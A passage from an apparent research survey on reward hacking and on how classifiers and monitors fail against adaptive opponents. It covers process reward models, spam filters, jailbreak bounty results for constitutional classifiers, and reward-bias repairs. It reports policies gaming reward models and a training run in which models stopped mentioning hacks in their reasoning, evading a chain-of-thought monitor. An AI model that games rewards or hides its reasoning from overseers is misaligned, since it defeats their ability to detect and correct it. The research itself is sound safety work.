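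### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Its designers hope this makes it harder to earn a reward for bad reasoning. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy on problems from a difficult mathematics competition, using only such scores as the reward. With one reward model, Skywork-1.5B, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%.

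To find out what had earned the higher score, they had GPT-4o rephrase the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics:

| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that, or 43%, so this part of the gain depended on wording. The other 57% does not necessarily reflect better reasoning, since rephrasing would preserve an elaborate but wrong argument, and the low accuracy suggests that many of the arguments were wrong.

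An earlier test had given little warning of this. When Tiwari and colleagues rephrased ordinary solutions, the average score fell by only 0.02. That test used a larger version of the reward model, which may explain the discrepancy. Or ordinary solutions may rarely have contained the wording that the policy later learned to use.

They also searched for token strings that raised the scores of flawed solutions. One 100-token string raised Skywork-1.5B's average score on new problems from 0.305 to 0.924. A second reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, resisted the attack. But when they trained a policy against it, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps, accuracy fell to zero, and every response became "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

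The scoring rule explains how this could happen. A solution's score was the lowest score of any of its steps, so adding tokens could not make up for a wrong step. The policy avoided wrong steps by making no mathematical claims. A developer could have predicted this exploit from the rule, but an attack that only adds text to existing solutions does not test for it.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports similar results with policies that learned to write empty or nonsensical responses. With a different version of the reward model, these responses disappeared, but the policy put its whole solution into a single long step, which also earned an undeserved reward.

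Scoring individual steps can also lead a model to leave its task unfinished. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes an agent that learned to edit video partly from a judge's score for each action. After 30 updates, the score for actions was still rising while the score for the finished result fell. The agent ran out of room before finishing in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% when only the result counted. It had apparently learned to repeat actions that the judge scored highly.

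### Leaky tests that training did not exploit

Training did not exploit the predictable errors in the tests for MBPP, a collection of short programming tasks. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two groups of policies on the same 250 tasks. One group earned its reward from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from a more thorough suite of about 105 tests per task.

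Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the thorough ones. These counts predicted where false passes would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On tasks the audit marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the thorough tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

The leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but policies trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower on new tasks, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75 points on the gap. The share of false passes stayed flat over 400 steps. Zhang also trained two other model families for 800 steps and again found no increase. The evidence is good for one family, but for the other, the experiment had about a 63% chance of missing a four-point rise.

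Part of the explanation is that the thorough tests have faults too, so only 47.6% of the false passes from the first model family were wrong programs. Many wrong programs were still rewarded, so something else must have kept the policies from exploiting those rewards.

One likely reason is that these errors, like the wrong answer keys in Zhu and Kang's experiment, had no trigger that worked across tasks, whereas "Thought Process:" works on every problem. The wrong programs looked like honest attempts, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes. On the task with the most persistent false passes, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the policy had not settled on one that passed.

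The training algorithm also gave wrong programs little advantage over correct ones, because a wrong program that passes the tests earns the same reward as a correct one that passes. Training specifically favours wrong code only when every passing program in a group is wrong, which happened in 12–14% of the groups where at least one program passed. The tests still separated good programs from bad ones on most tasks, so learning to program better still reliably increased the reward.

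Gupta and Joshi also describe a checker for logic puzzles where, unlike with the programming tests, the same exploit worked on many puzzles. The checker was meant to reward models for finding a general rule, but it tested only the labels that the rule assigned to the examples, so a model could pass by listing each label. From about step 250, the checker's reward and the true reward diverged.

Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the 800-step runs reused the same 250 tasks. A more capable model might learn a strategy that passes many leaky tests, such as handling only the inputs a short test is likely to include.

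## Classifiers and monitors facing adaptive opponents

A policy in training may gain little from scattered flaws like those in the MBPP tests. But someone trying to get a harmful request past a safety classifier needs only one error they can exploit every time, even if the classifier handles everything else well.

Suppose two classifiers each miss 1% of the harmful requests in a test set. One makes its mistakes at random, so every new request has a 1% chance of getting through. The other misses every request written in one unusual style, which makes up 1% of the test set, and catches the rest. People then try to get answers to 1,000 different harmful questions. They retry each question until it gets through, and they tell each other what worked.

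| | Random misses | Misses in one style |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempts to get the first answer | 100 | 100 |
| Average attempts to get the other 999 | 99,900 | 999 |
| Blocked attempts in total | 99,000 | 99 |
| Share of attempts that get through | 1% | 91% |

Blocked attempts alert the operator. If the operator suspends an account after ten of them, someone facing random misses has about a 10% chance of getting an answer before that happens. Someone who already knows the style that gets through never triggers a block. Random misses are safe only with some limit on blocked attempts, because a program that can retry forever will get an answer about once every hundred attempts.

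### Spam filters

Email providers faced adaptive opponents long before AI developers did. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Their filter used naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each word as if the words were independent. Each word contributes the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail, and the filter blocks a message if the total exceeds a threshold.

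Each change to a message reduces the spammer's utility, and delivery increases it. He looks for the changes that bring the total below the threshold with the smallest loss of utility, and makes them if that loss is less than the gain from delivery. For example, if a word occurs in 20% of legitimate messages and 2% of spam, adding it lowers the total by about 2.5, so a message that is 9 points over the threshold needs four such words. In the experiments, each added word reduced utility by 1 and delivery increased it by 20, so adding four words would leave a net gain of 16.

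Dalvi and colleagues tested the filter on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list had received. They also built a filter that anticipates the spammer's changes. These are the results when blocking a legitimate message costs ten times as much as missing a spam message:

| What the spammer can do | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the anticipating filter |
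|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | Not tested |
| Add words at a fixed cost each | 481 | 93 |
| Add words at a cost per letter | 477 | 94 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

A test on unaltered mail would have shown that the ordinary filter missed 20% of spam. Once the spammer could add words, the filter missed all of it. A developer could have predicted this from the filter's weights by listing the words that count most strongly towards "legitimate" and adding them to known spam.

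For each message, the anticipating filter also considers which original spam messages the spammer would have turned into it. This works because the spammer makes only the changes he needs, so a disguised message scores just below the threshold, and undoing any one change would raise its score back above the threshold. The filter also blocked fewer legitimate messages (none instead of two when the spammer added words). A spammer rarely sends undisguised spam, so a message that looks like obvious spam is more likely to be legitimate.

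This recovery depends on strong assumptions. The anticipating filter knows the spammer's costs and method exactly, and the spammer assumes that he faces an ordinary filter. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the two sides never settled. Words that spammers added to look innocent became signs of spam, so spammers stopped using them, and the words began to look innocent again. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption that an attacker knows the filter perfectly and studied how much he has to learn about it.

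### Features that are cheap to change

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, generalized the problem to anyone who wants a favourable verdict, such as an applicant for a loan or a college place. Their game has two players, the Jury and the Contestant:

1. The Jury chooses a classifier f, which accepts (1) or rejects (0).
2. The Contestant, whose true features are x, learns about f and presents features y instead, choosing y to maximize f(y) − c(x, y), where c is the cost of the change.
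3. The Jury succeeds if its verdict f(y) matches the correct verdict on the original x.

Suppose applicants deserve acceptance if their true score is above 70, and raising their apparent score takes 0.1 units of effort per point. Acceptance is worth 1 unit of effort, so an applicant will add up to ten points. If the Jury sets the bar at 70, everyone above 60 gets in. If it sets the bar at 80, only those above 70 will make the effort to reach it, and every decision is correct. However, deserving applicants with true scores between 70 and 80 now have to inflate their scores to get in. The higher bar also fails if some applicants can inflate their scores with less effort, since someone who needs only 0.05 units per point can get from 61 to 80.

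The same reasoning identifies a classifier's weak features. Let w be the amount by which one unit of a feature lowers the suspicion score, k the cost of changing the feature by one unit, and B the value of getting through. Hiding g points of suspicion costs gk/w, so an opponent can profitably hide anything up to

g = Bw/k

For the added word in the spam example, this is 20 × 2.5 / 1 = 50 points, if the spammer can find enough words like it. A feature is therefore weak if the classifier gives it a large weight and opponents can change it easily. Ordinary training ignores how easy a feature is to change. It gives a feature a large weight if it predicted well in past data, when nobody had a reason to change it.

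It also matters whether changing a feature changes the outcome it predicts. A borrower who pays off a debt to improve her credit score becomes a safer borrower, so the lender loses nothing by rewarding her. If she only moves the debt to an account that the lender can't see, her score improves but the risk remains. Hardt and colleagues' definition doesn't distinguish these cases, because it measures the accuracy of every verdict against the original features. Miller, Milli and Hardt later argued in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that anyone designing a classifier to encourage real improvement has to work out which features cause the outcome.

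Finding the best classifier can be computationally hard even when the Jury knows all the costs. Hardt and colleagues gave efficient, nearly optimal algorithms for "separable" costs, where the cost of a change is a value assigned to the new features minus a value assigned to the old ones, or zero if the difference is negative. They also proved that the general problem is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that no polynomial-time algorithm can find even a local optimum, meaning a classifier that no small adjustment would improve, unless a whole class of local-search problems can be solved in polynomial time. A defender can also raise the cost of deception without changing the classifier. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies audits as a way to do this. If the defender checks 5% of accepted cases and a caught deception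 costs the opponent 40, deception costs an extra 2 on average.

### Errors that appear only under optimization

A spam filter's weakness is visible in its weights, but some classifiers can pass every audit on ordinary inputs and still be easy to fool. Suppose a program diagnoses an illness from scans of 10,000 pixels. Each pixel is on average 0.02 units brighter than a reference level if the patient is ill and 0.02 units darker if the patient is healthy, with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. A single pixel is almost useless for diagnosis, but the noise in the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the program can use that average to diagnose 97.7% of patients correctly.

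Someone then darkens every pixel in an ill patient's scan by 0.04, a twenty-fifth of the ordinary noise. The scan is now statistically identical to a healthy patient's, and the program misses the illness 97.7% of the time.

An audit of unaltered scans would give no warning. If half of all patients are ill and the program reports the correct probability of illness for each scan, its average residual is zero in any group of scans selected by their content, so no auditor could predict its errors from the scans, even with unlimited labels. Adding altered scans to the training data wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because the program can't distinguish an altered scan from a healthy one by its pixels. The clinic would need information that the alteration doesn't affect, such as a second scan.

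An adversarial example is an input with a small change that causes a wrong verdict. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues traced these examples to "non-robust features", patterns like the one in the scans that predict the correct label well on ordinary data but reverse under a small change. They found such features throughout standard image collections.

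In one experiment, researchers altered training images slightly so that a network mistook each for another class, and then relabelled the images to match the mistakes. The new labels looked wrong to people, but a new network trained only on these images did well on ordinary, correctly labelled ones, so the alterations must have contained real information about the classes. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) explains how this helps account for transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one network to fool others. Networks with different designs and training sets learn the same non-robust features, patterns that small alterations can change, because those features are useful for classification, so keeping a classifier secret is only a partial defence.

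Preetum Nakkiran replied in 2019 with *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks, and training a new network on them did not help it classify ordinary images. Some adversarial examples are therefore specific to a single network. A defender could catch these by comparing the network's output with a second network's, but both networks may make the same error if it comes from a useful pattern in the data.

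*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. Small changes to many irrelevant features can then add up to a large change in the one that determines the verdict.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published two accounts of how it builds classifiers and tests them against people who search for errors. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes one classifier that reads requests and another that reads answers, both trained on data generated from a "constitution", a written description of permitted and forbidden content. When a new threat appears, developers can revise the constitution and generate new data. A large pool of harmless requests and answers helps limit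 false positives.

In the 2026 successor, Cunningham and colleagues measured false positives and false negatives on different inputs. For false positives, they set most of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats, then measured how much of Anthropic's traffic each system would refuse.

To find false negatives, they offered bounties to people who could get a guarded model to answer eight forbidden questions. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single method worked on more than five of the questions, with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unguarded model. This measure suits adaptive opponents because it counts errors they can reuse, which a classifier could still have even if it blocked 99.9% of attempts.

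| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Linear probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues had reported. Most of that improvement doesn't come from the new design, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

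The evidence on vulnerabilities is promising but limited. At the top-row system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The tests also used different questions and bounties. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found broad weaknesses in the third-row system. A language model graded the answers, so the measure of harm is also a proxy.

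The researchers found two classes of weakness in the older design. In both, content could look harmless to a classifier that saw only part of the exchange. This suggested a fix that didn't depend on knowing each attack. They showed the classifier that had read requests the answers as well, without any special training. The rate of vulnerabilities roughly halved. The extra context probably helped, but the older system had also used a smaller model to read answers, which may account for part of the gain.

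Running a larger model on every exchange took more computation, so the later systems use a first stage that needs little computation to decide which exchanges need a closer look. A false positive at this stage adds some computation but doesn't cause a refusal, so the threshold can be low. In the final system, a linear probe on the guarded model's activations passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The verdict on that traffic depends on a weighted average of both scores.

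Combining detectors helps most when they make different mistakes. If two detectors each miss 2% of attacks, 0.04% of attacks get past both when their errors are independent, but 2% do when their errors are identical. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe's scores were less correlated with the separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. Averaging the probe's and the classifier's scores let fewer attacks through than using either alone.

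That comparison probably makes the combination look better than it is. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights on the same exchanges they tested on, although equal weights did nearly as well. The attacks were also a fixed set, so nobody was adapting to the probe. The bounty test of the final system is better evidence, because its 198,000 attempts came from people who could see what failed and try something else.

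### A penalty on written reasoning

A model in training can also be an opponent. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning has a predictable blind spot, because it can't detect a plan that the model doesn't write down. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that this kind of monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. If developers penalize a model for misbehaviour that the monitor finds, the model can avoid the penalty by stopping the misbehaviour or by no longer mentioning it in its reasoning.

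Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. Over the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start.

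A developer who tracked only the reasoning would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. Even a monitor that recognized every open mention would have caught only 63.6% of hacks, down from 88.8%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, the number missed would have risen from 11.2 to about 46.

The same figures imply that openly mentioned hacks fell by only about 10%, from 88.8 to 80. So the terminology measure, which fell 61%, can't be a simple count of open hacks. The model may have used fewer telltale words per hack, or the terms may also have appeared in responses without hacks.

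This blind spot had all the features of an exploitable error. Silence helped the policy avoid the penalty, it worked on every task, and 11.2% of hacks were already silent at the start. The comparison run makes the penalty the likely cause, though the evidence is only one small run and one comparison. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the result in Google's announcement of the model, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

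Even without such penalties, the blind spot may grow. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two abilities that make a model harder to monitor. Better pretraining and some changes in architecture improved the ability to solve problems without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase the ability to control what the reasoning contains. The researchers call these measures imperfect, but expect more capable models to be harder to monitor.

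Developers can also overlook such an ability in a model they have already released. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning better than any current model, but that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for this didn't exist yet.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports on the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of frontier models. Many of the properties that monitoring relies on were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A monitor's miss rate on one model may therefore underestimate its miss rate on the next, and developers can't correct the estimate from the reasoning alone. Google could count the hacks that didn't appear in the reasoning only because it could recognize hacking in the solutions themselves.

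## Repairing a predictable error and checking the repair

Once a developer can predict a proxy's error, the obvious repair is to subtract it. If long answers score 0.4 points too high, taking 0.4 points off every long answer should stop training from rewarding length. Checking the repair is harder, because the repaired proxy can pass a repeat of the audit that found the error even if the repair makes the trained model worse.

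### Subtracting a feature

*Reward Bias Substitution* describes a calculation that several published repairs share. The developer records a few features of each response, such as its length and how confident it sounds. A regression then finds the weighted sum of these features that best matches the proxy's scores on the audit distribution. If Φ is the list of features and R the proxy's score, the weights are

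g = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E[ΦR]

The weight gᵢ is the proxy's linear reliance on feature φᵢ. The repair removes that feature's contribution:

repaired score = R − gᵢφᵢ

If the developer reruns the regression on the same data, the weight on the repaired feature will be exactly zero and the other weights will be unchanged. This follows from the algebra, so the audit would pass even if the original weight was justified. In the earlier example, answers with headings scored 1 point higher than other answers but were only 0.8 points better. Subtracting the whole point would replace an overestimate of 0.2 with an underestimate of 0.8, and the audit would show no reliance on headings.

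### When another bias takes over

A repair can also change features that the developer did not target. Suppose a reward model adds 0.4 points for each standard deviation of length and 0.3 for each standard deviation of expressed confidence, and that neither makes an answer better. In the starting policy's answers, the two features are normally distributed with a correlation of −0.5, because longer answers hedge more. Under the exponential tilt with β = 1, the average of each feature shifts by its own weight plus the correlation times the other feature's weight:

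| Reward | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25 | 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10 |
| Length removed | −0.5 × 0.3 = −0.15 | 0.30 |

The reward model's weight on confidence stays at 0.3, but the policy's confidence rises three times as much after the repair. The reward for length had held confidence down by favouring long, hedged answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* is named after this kind of failure, where removing one bias pushes the policy towards another.

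If length and confidence were uncorrelated in the starting policy's answers, confidence would rise by 0.3 with or without the repair. The same repair to the same reward model can therefore have different side effects on different policies.

The paper classifies a repair by comparing the policy trained on the original proxy with the policy trained on the repaired one:

| True reward | Other irrelevant features stay the same | Another irrelevant feature changes |
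|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent non-op | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

Overcorrection can mean that the developer subtracted too much, or that the feature carried useful information. Subtracting only a fraction of gᵢφᵢ can distinguish these cases. If some fraction gives a better policy than the original proxy, the full repair was too large. The outcome of a repair can also depend on whose judgements the developer used to estimate the reliance, since people and language models react differently to length.

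### What an audit cannot determine

*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score computed on the audit distribution can always distinguish successful mitigation, contaminated success, bias substitution and overcorrection. The proof uses four starting policies and keeps everything else the same, including the proxy, the repair and the audit data. Any such score is therefore identical in all four cases, even if it uses the true value of every audited response. But the way the features vary together differs across the policies' own answers, so training leads to a different outcome for each policy.

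The proof applies only when the audit data come from a source other than the starting policy, as in most reward-model benchmarks. A developer with unlimited answers from the starting policy and a true value for each could calculate the effect of training from the tilt formula. In practice, the answers that dominate after training may be too rare beforehand to appear in any sample of practical size.

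A matching theorem shows that policy-induced data are enough to identify the outcome with a simple rule, provided the developer measures the true reward and every irrelevant feature on the outputs of both trained policies. The theorem follows almost immediately from the definitions, which use those same measurements. The rule requires a complete list of irrelevant features, so a developer who tracks only length and flattery can't rule out a shift to another one.

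Audit scores are still informative. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise, then optimized policies against each. The reward models' ranking accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the policies' results under best-of-n sampling and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. In another study, the reward model with the highest benchmark score produced the weakest of four policies, though the policies' averages differed by only 1.2 points and each came from a single run.

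### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To look for bias substitution in real training, *Reward Bias Substitution* trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model, subtracting a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. Each setting had four runs of 600 steps. The trained models then answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and open questions from TriviaQA. For each TriviaQA answer, they also gave a probability that it was right.

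| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered it a success, but the model got open questions wrong more often while sounding slightly more confident. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty must have caused them.

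The evidence that optimization pressure moved from length to confidence is weaker. Stated confidence rose by only four percentage points, while accuracy fell by 15, and the 95% interval for the final accuracy was 29% to 52%. The experiment did not test whether the reward model's preference for confident answers caused the rise in confidence. The penalty was also a fixed amount, with no estimate of how much the reward model relied on length, so the larger penalty may have been too strong.

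The side effect can differ between reward models. In an earlier study that the paper cites, policies trained with a similar length penalty drifted towards over-cautious refusals instead. That study gave examples of the refusals but did not compare how often penalized and unpenalized policies produced them.

### What published repairs report

*Reward Bias Substitution* also reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases in reward models and policies. None reported enough to meet the paper's standard for a successful mitigation. Five showed true reward falling in at least one setting, though two did so only when the paper retested their methods. Another 12 measured an improvement in the trained policy but not the changes in a stated list of other features. The remaining 13 did not measure the true reward of an optimized policy. Many of these repairs may work well, but their published results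 don't rule out that another bias replaced the one they reduced.

One of the retested methods, which fits a curve to scores against length and subtracts it, nearly eliminated the overall correlation between length and score but not the correlation among answers to the same prompt. When five reward models each chose the best of 64 answers to general prompts, the correction made three switch from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. On mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers after the correction. The corrected models' choices won between 48.2% and 51.2% of length-controlled comparisons against the original models' choices, so the correction slightly helped some models and slightly harmed others.

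The paper recommends testing a repair with best-of-n sampling or a short training run, on at least two starting policies from different model families. The developer should report changes in correctness, length, confidence and flattery, along with the spread of scores before and after the repair. The spread matters because a repair that shrinks all score differences acts like a lower β, so the policy exploits the remaining errors less but also improves less.

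### Where to spend expert labels

These tests reveal a bad repair only after some optimization. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask which responses an expert should label beforehand so that the repaired proxy is safe to optimize. They prove that

loss ≤ (β/2) × C × Var(h − r)

The loss is how far the trained policy falls short of one trained on the true reward, after subtracting the drift penalty from both. The true reward is h, the repaired proxy is r, and the variance is over the source of the labelled responses. The coverage factor C is the largest ratio of any response's probability under a policy to its probability in the source, taken over all policies between the one trained on r and the one trained on h.

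A repair can therefore look accurate on the labelled responses and still fail if training makes some response far more common than it was among them. The developer can't calculate C exactly because it depends on the unknown true reward. Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that the true reward and the repaired proxy are both within a set distance of the current proxy. For each response, they take the highest probability that training on any reward within that distance could give it, then scale these probabilities so they add up to one. The resulting envelope distribution has the smallest possible worst-case coverage factor.

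To sample from the envelope, a developer can train a model against the unrepaired proxy, generate responses from it, and accept rarer ones with higher probability. An expert labels the accepted responses, then the developer repairs the proxy and trains the starting model again. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about distance usually can't be verified.

### A hundred rare bad answers

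They illustrate the value of this with a simple model of rare errors. Suppose a policy gives a good answer 99% of the time and each of 100 bad answers 0.01% of the time. The proxy correctly scores the good answer at 0, but it scores each bad answer at +1 when its true value is −1. The proxy's mean squared error on ordinary output is only 0.01 × 2² = 0.04.

With β = 10, training multiplies the odds of a bad answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so bad answers make up 99.6% of the output. Without any repair, C is also about 100, because training raises the share of bad answers from 1% to almost 100%. The bound on the loss is about 5 × 100 × 0.04 = 20, while the actual loss is 1.45. The bound is loose, but it correctly shows that a low average error offers little protection.

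Now suppose an expert's label corrects the proxy's score for that exact answer and no other. The table compares ways to choose answers for labelling, allowing a 5% chance of failure:

| Source of answers | Labels | Result after training |
|---|---|---|
| The starting policy | 7,142 | At least 96.4% of outputs are still bad |
| The envelope | 1,536 | Fewer than one output in a million is bad |

The 96.4% figure is a cautious bound. After 7,142 ordinary labels, 49 of the 100 bad answers would still be unlabelled on average, and training would make about 99% of outputs bad. If even one stayed unlabelled, 69% of outputs would be bad, because training would concentrate on that answer. Finding all 100 would take about 52,000 ordinary labels on average.

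Of the theorems behind these figures, the one for ordinary labels requires at least 24 bad answers, and the one for the envelope requires β to be at least ln 99, or about 4.6. The envelope theorem also depends on two settings for the assumed distance from the proxy. M limits the standard deviation of the difference, and S limits its range. With β = 10, 2M and S must both be at least (ln 200)/10, or about 0.53. The example meets the conditions on β and the number of bad answers, and the developer can choose M and S to meet the remaining one.

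An auditor needs far fewer labels if the errors are predictable. Suppose the 100 bad answers shared a visible feature, so that an auditor could recognize all of them from one example. Then 299 ordinary labels would give a 95% chance of finding that example. The auditor would need many more labels if there were a large number of rare errors that each needed a separate correction.

### Invented vital signs and flattering answers

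Dandapanthula and colleagues tested envelope sampling on clinical notes. Qwen3-4B wrote notes from transcripts of medical appointments, and a larger model judged how complete they were. The judge gave credit for documented vital signs even when Qwen3-4B had invented them. In one appointment, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked completely normal, but the note listed a blood pressure of 120/80 and several other made-up figures. The judge gave it full marks.

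GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the true labels in place of physicians. Another model read eight labelled notes and rewrote the judge's instructions to fix the errors it found. The researchers then trained the note writer against each revised judge for 128 updates, with three runs per method.

| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Average quality, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.6% | 0.651 |
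| Trained after labelling ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

After 32 updates, each trained model invented three or more vital signs in 0.5% of notes, so a very short test run would not have revealed the difference between them. The later difference is fairly well supported, but the rate for ordinary notes has a wide interval, from 4.7% to 42.2%.

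The researchers also studied a judge that rewarded agreement with a user's wrong answers to trivia questions. The starting model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Optimizing against the unrepaired judge at β = 4 would raise this to 37.7%. Repairing the judge with 256 ordinary labels would lower the rate only to 33.5%, while 256 envelope labels would lower it to 2.1%. Each question had only two possible answers, so the researchers could calculate these results from the tilt formula without training.

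A simpler method did nearly as well in the trivia task and at least as well in the clinical one. It labels outputs from the model trained against the unrepaired judge, without favouring the rarer ones. After 64 updates in the clinical task, severe fabrication appeared in one of 192 notes with this method, four with the envelope and 29 with ordinary labels. In the trivia task, 256 of these labels reduced errors to 4.8%. In the model with 100 bad answers, about 760 such labels would find them all with 95% probability.

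The envelope has a clearer advantage when the proxy overrates some bad answers much more than others. A trained model then usually produces the most overrated answer, so labeling its output reveals that error but not the others. In simulations with four unequal errors, labeling samples from the envelope revealed all four. However, drawing those samples by accepting and rejecting candidates would have taken about 13 million attempts per accepted sample in one such case. Dandapanthula and colleagues suggest training a model to sample from the envelope directly. This worked in small simulations, but they have not yet demonstrated it at scale for language models.

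### Repairs during training

A developer can also keep repairing the reward while the policy trains. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) had a large language model read 32 of the policy's responses and their scores every five steps. The model looked for undesirable behaviours among responses that scored above average for their prompt, and could add one penalty to a list each time. A smaller model checked every training response against the list, and each behaviour it found lowered the response's score by 0.5 points. Penalties came off the list once the policy stopped triggering them.

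They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on counselling and on creative writing, using separate benchmarks to estimate true quality:

| Task | Reward model alone: best score, final score | With evolving penalties: best score, final score |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 3.69, 3.37 | 3.92, 3.80 |
| Creative writing | 58.9, 54.8 | 62.1, 60.5 |

When training used only the reward model, its score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. The share of counselling replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic". With penalties added, "Okay" spread in the same way until a penalty covered it. The most common habits persisted at low rates after they were penalised, while rarer ones disappeared within a few steps. The penalties delayed and reduced the decline in benchmark scores, which still ended a little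 below their best in both tasks.

Baldo and colleagues also tried a more permanent repair by retraining the reward model on the behaviours the search had found. The policy still hacked the retrained reward model, and evolving penalties again gave better results than the reward model alone. This is probably because retraining corrects only the behaviours already found, and the next policy can learn others. With evolving penalties, the search adapts as the policy changes, but this method too has a limit, since it depends on one language model identifying the problem and another detecting it reliably.

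Developers can harden a language-model judge in much the same way, by training it to reject responses that have fooled it. Testing it on those same responses would show whether it had learned to reject them, but not whether others could still fool it. Gupta and Joshi cite a search through judges' own likely outputs that found tokens with false-positive rates above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. Those rates are an upper bound. More realistic tokens added to a response fooled judges based on Llama 27.5–58% of the time and those based on Qwen or Gemma at most 23% of the time. After hardening a judge, developers therefore need to search it for weaknesses again, at least as thoroughly as in the search that produced its training examples.

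### Ensembles that share errors

Another common repair is to average several reward models or judges, so that a bad response scores well only if most of them overrate it. As with combined safety classifiers, this helps most when they make different mistakes. But reward models trained on the same human choices are likely to share biases, such as a preference for longer responses. Averaging doesn't remove these shared biases, so the policy can still exploit them.

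*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reported that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking. They reduced it more when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when the members differed only in fine-tuning. But some forms of hacking remained because every member made similar errors.

Gupta and Joshi cite a more recent estimate that nine leading judges carry about two effective votes. A simple model gives a sense of what this means. Suppose each judge's error has the same variance and every pair of errors has correlation c. Averaging n judges leaves this fraction of a single judge's error variance:

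c + (1 − c)/n

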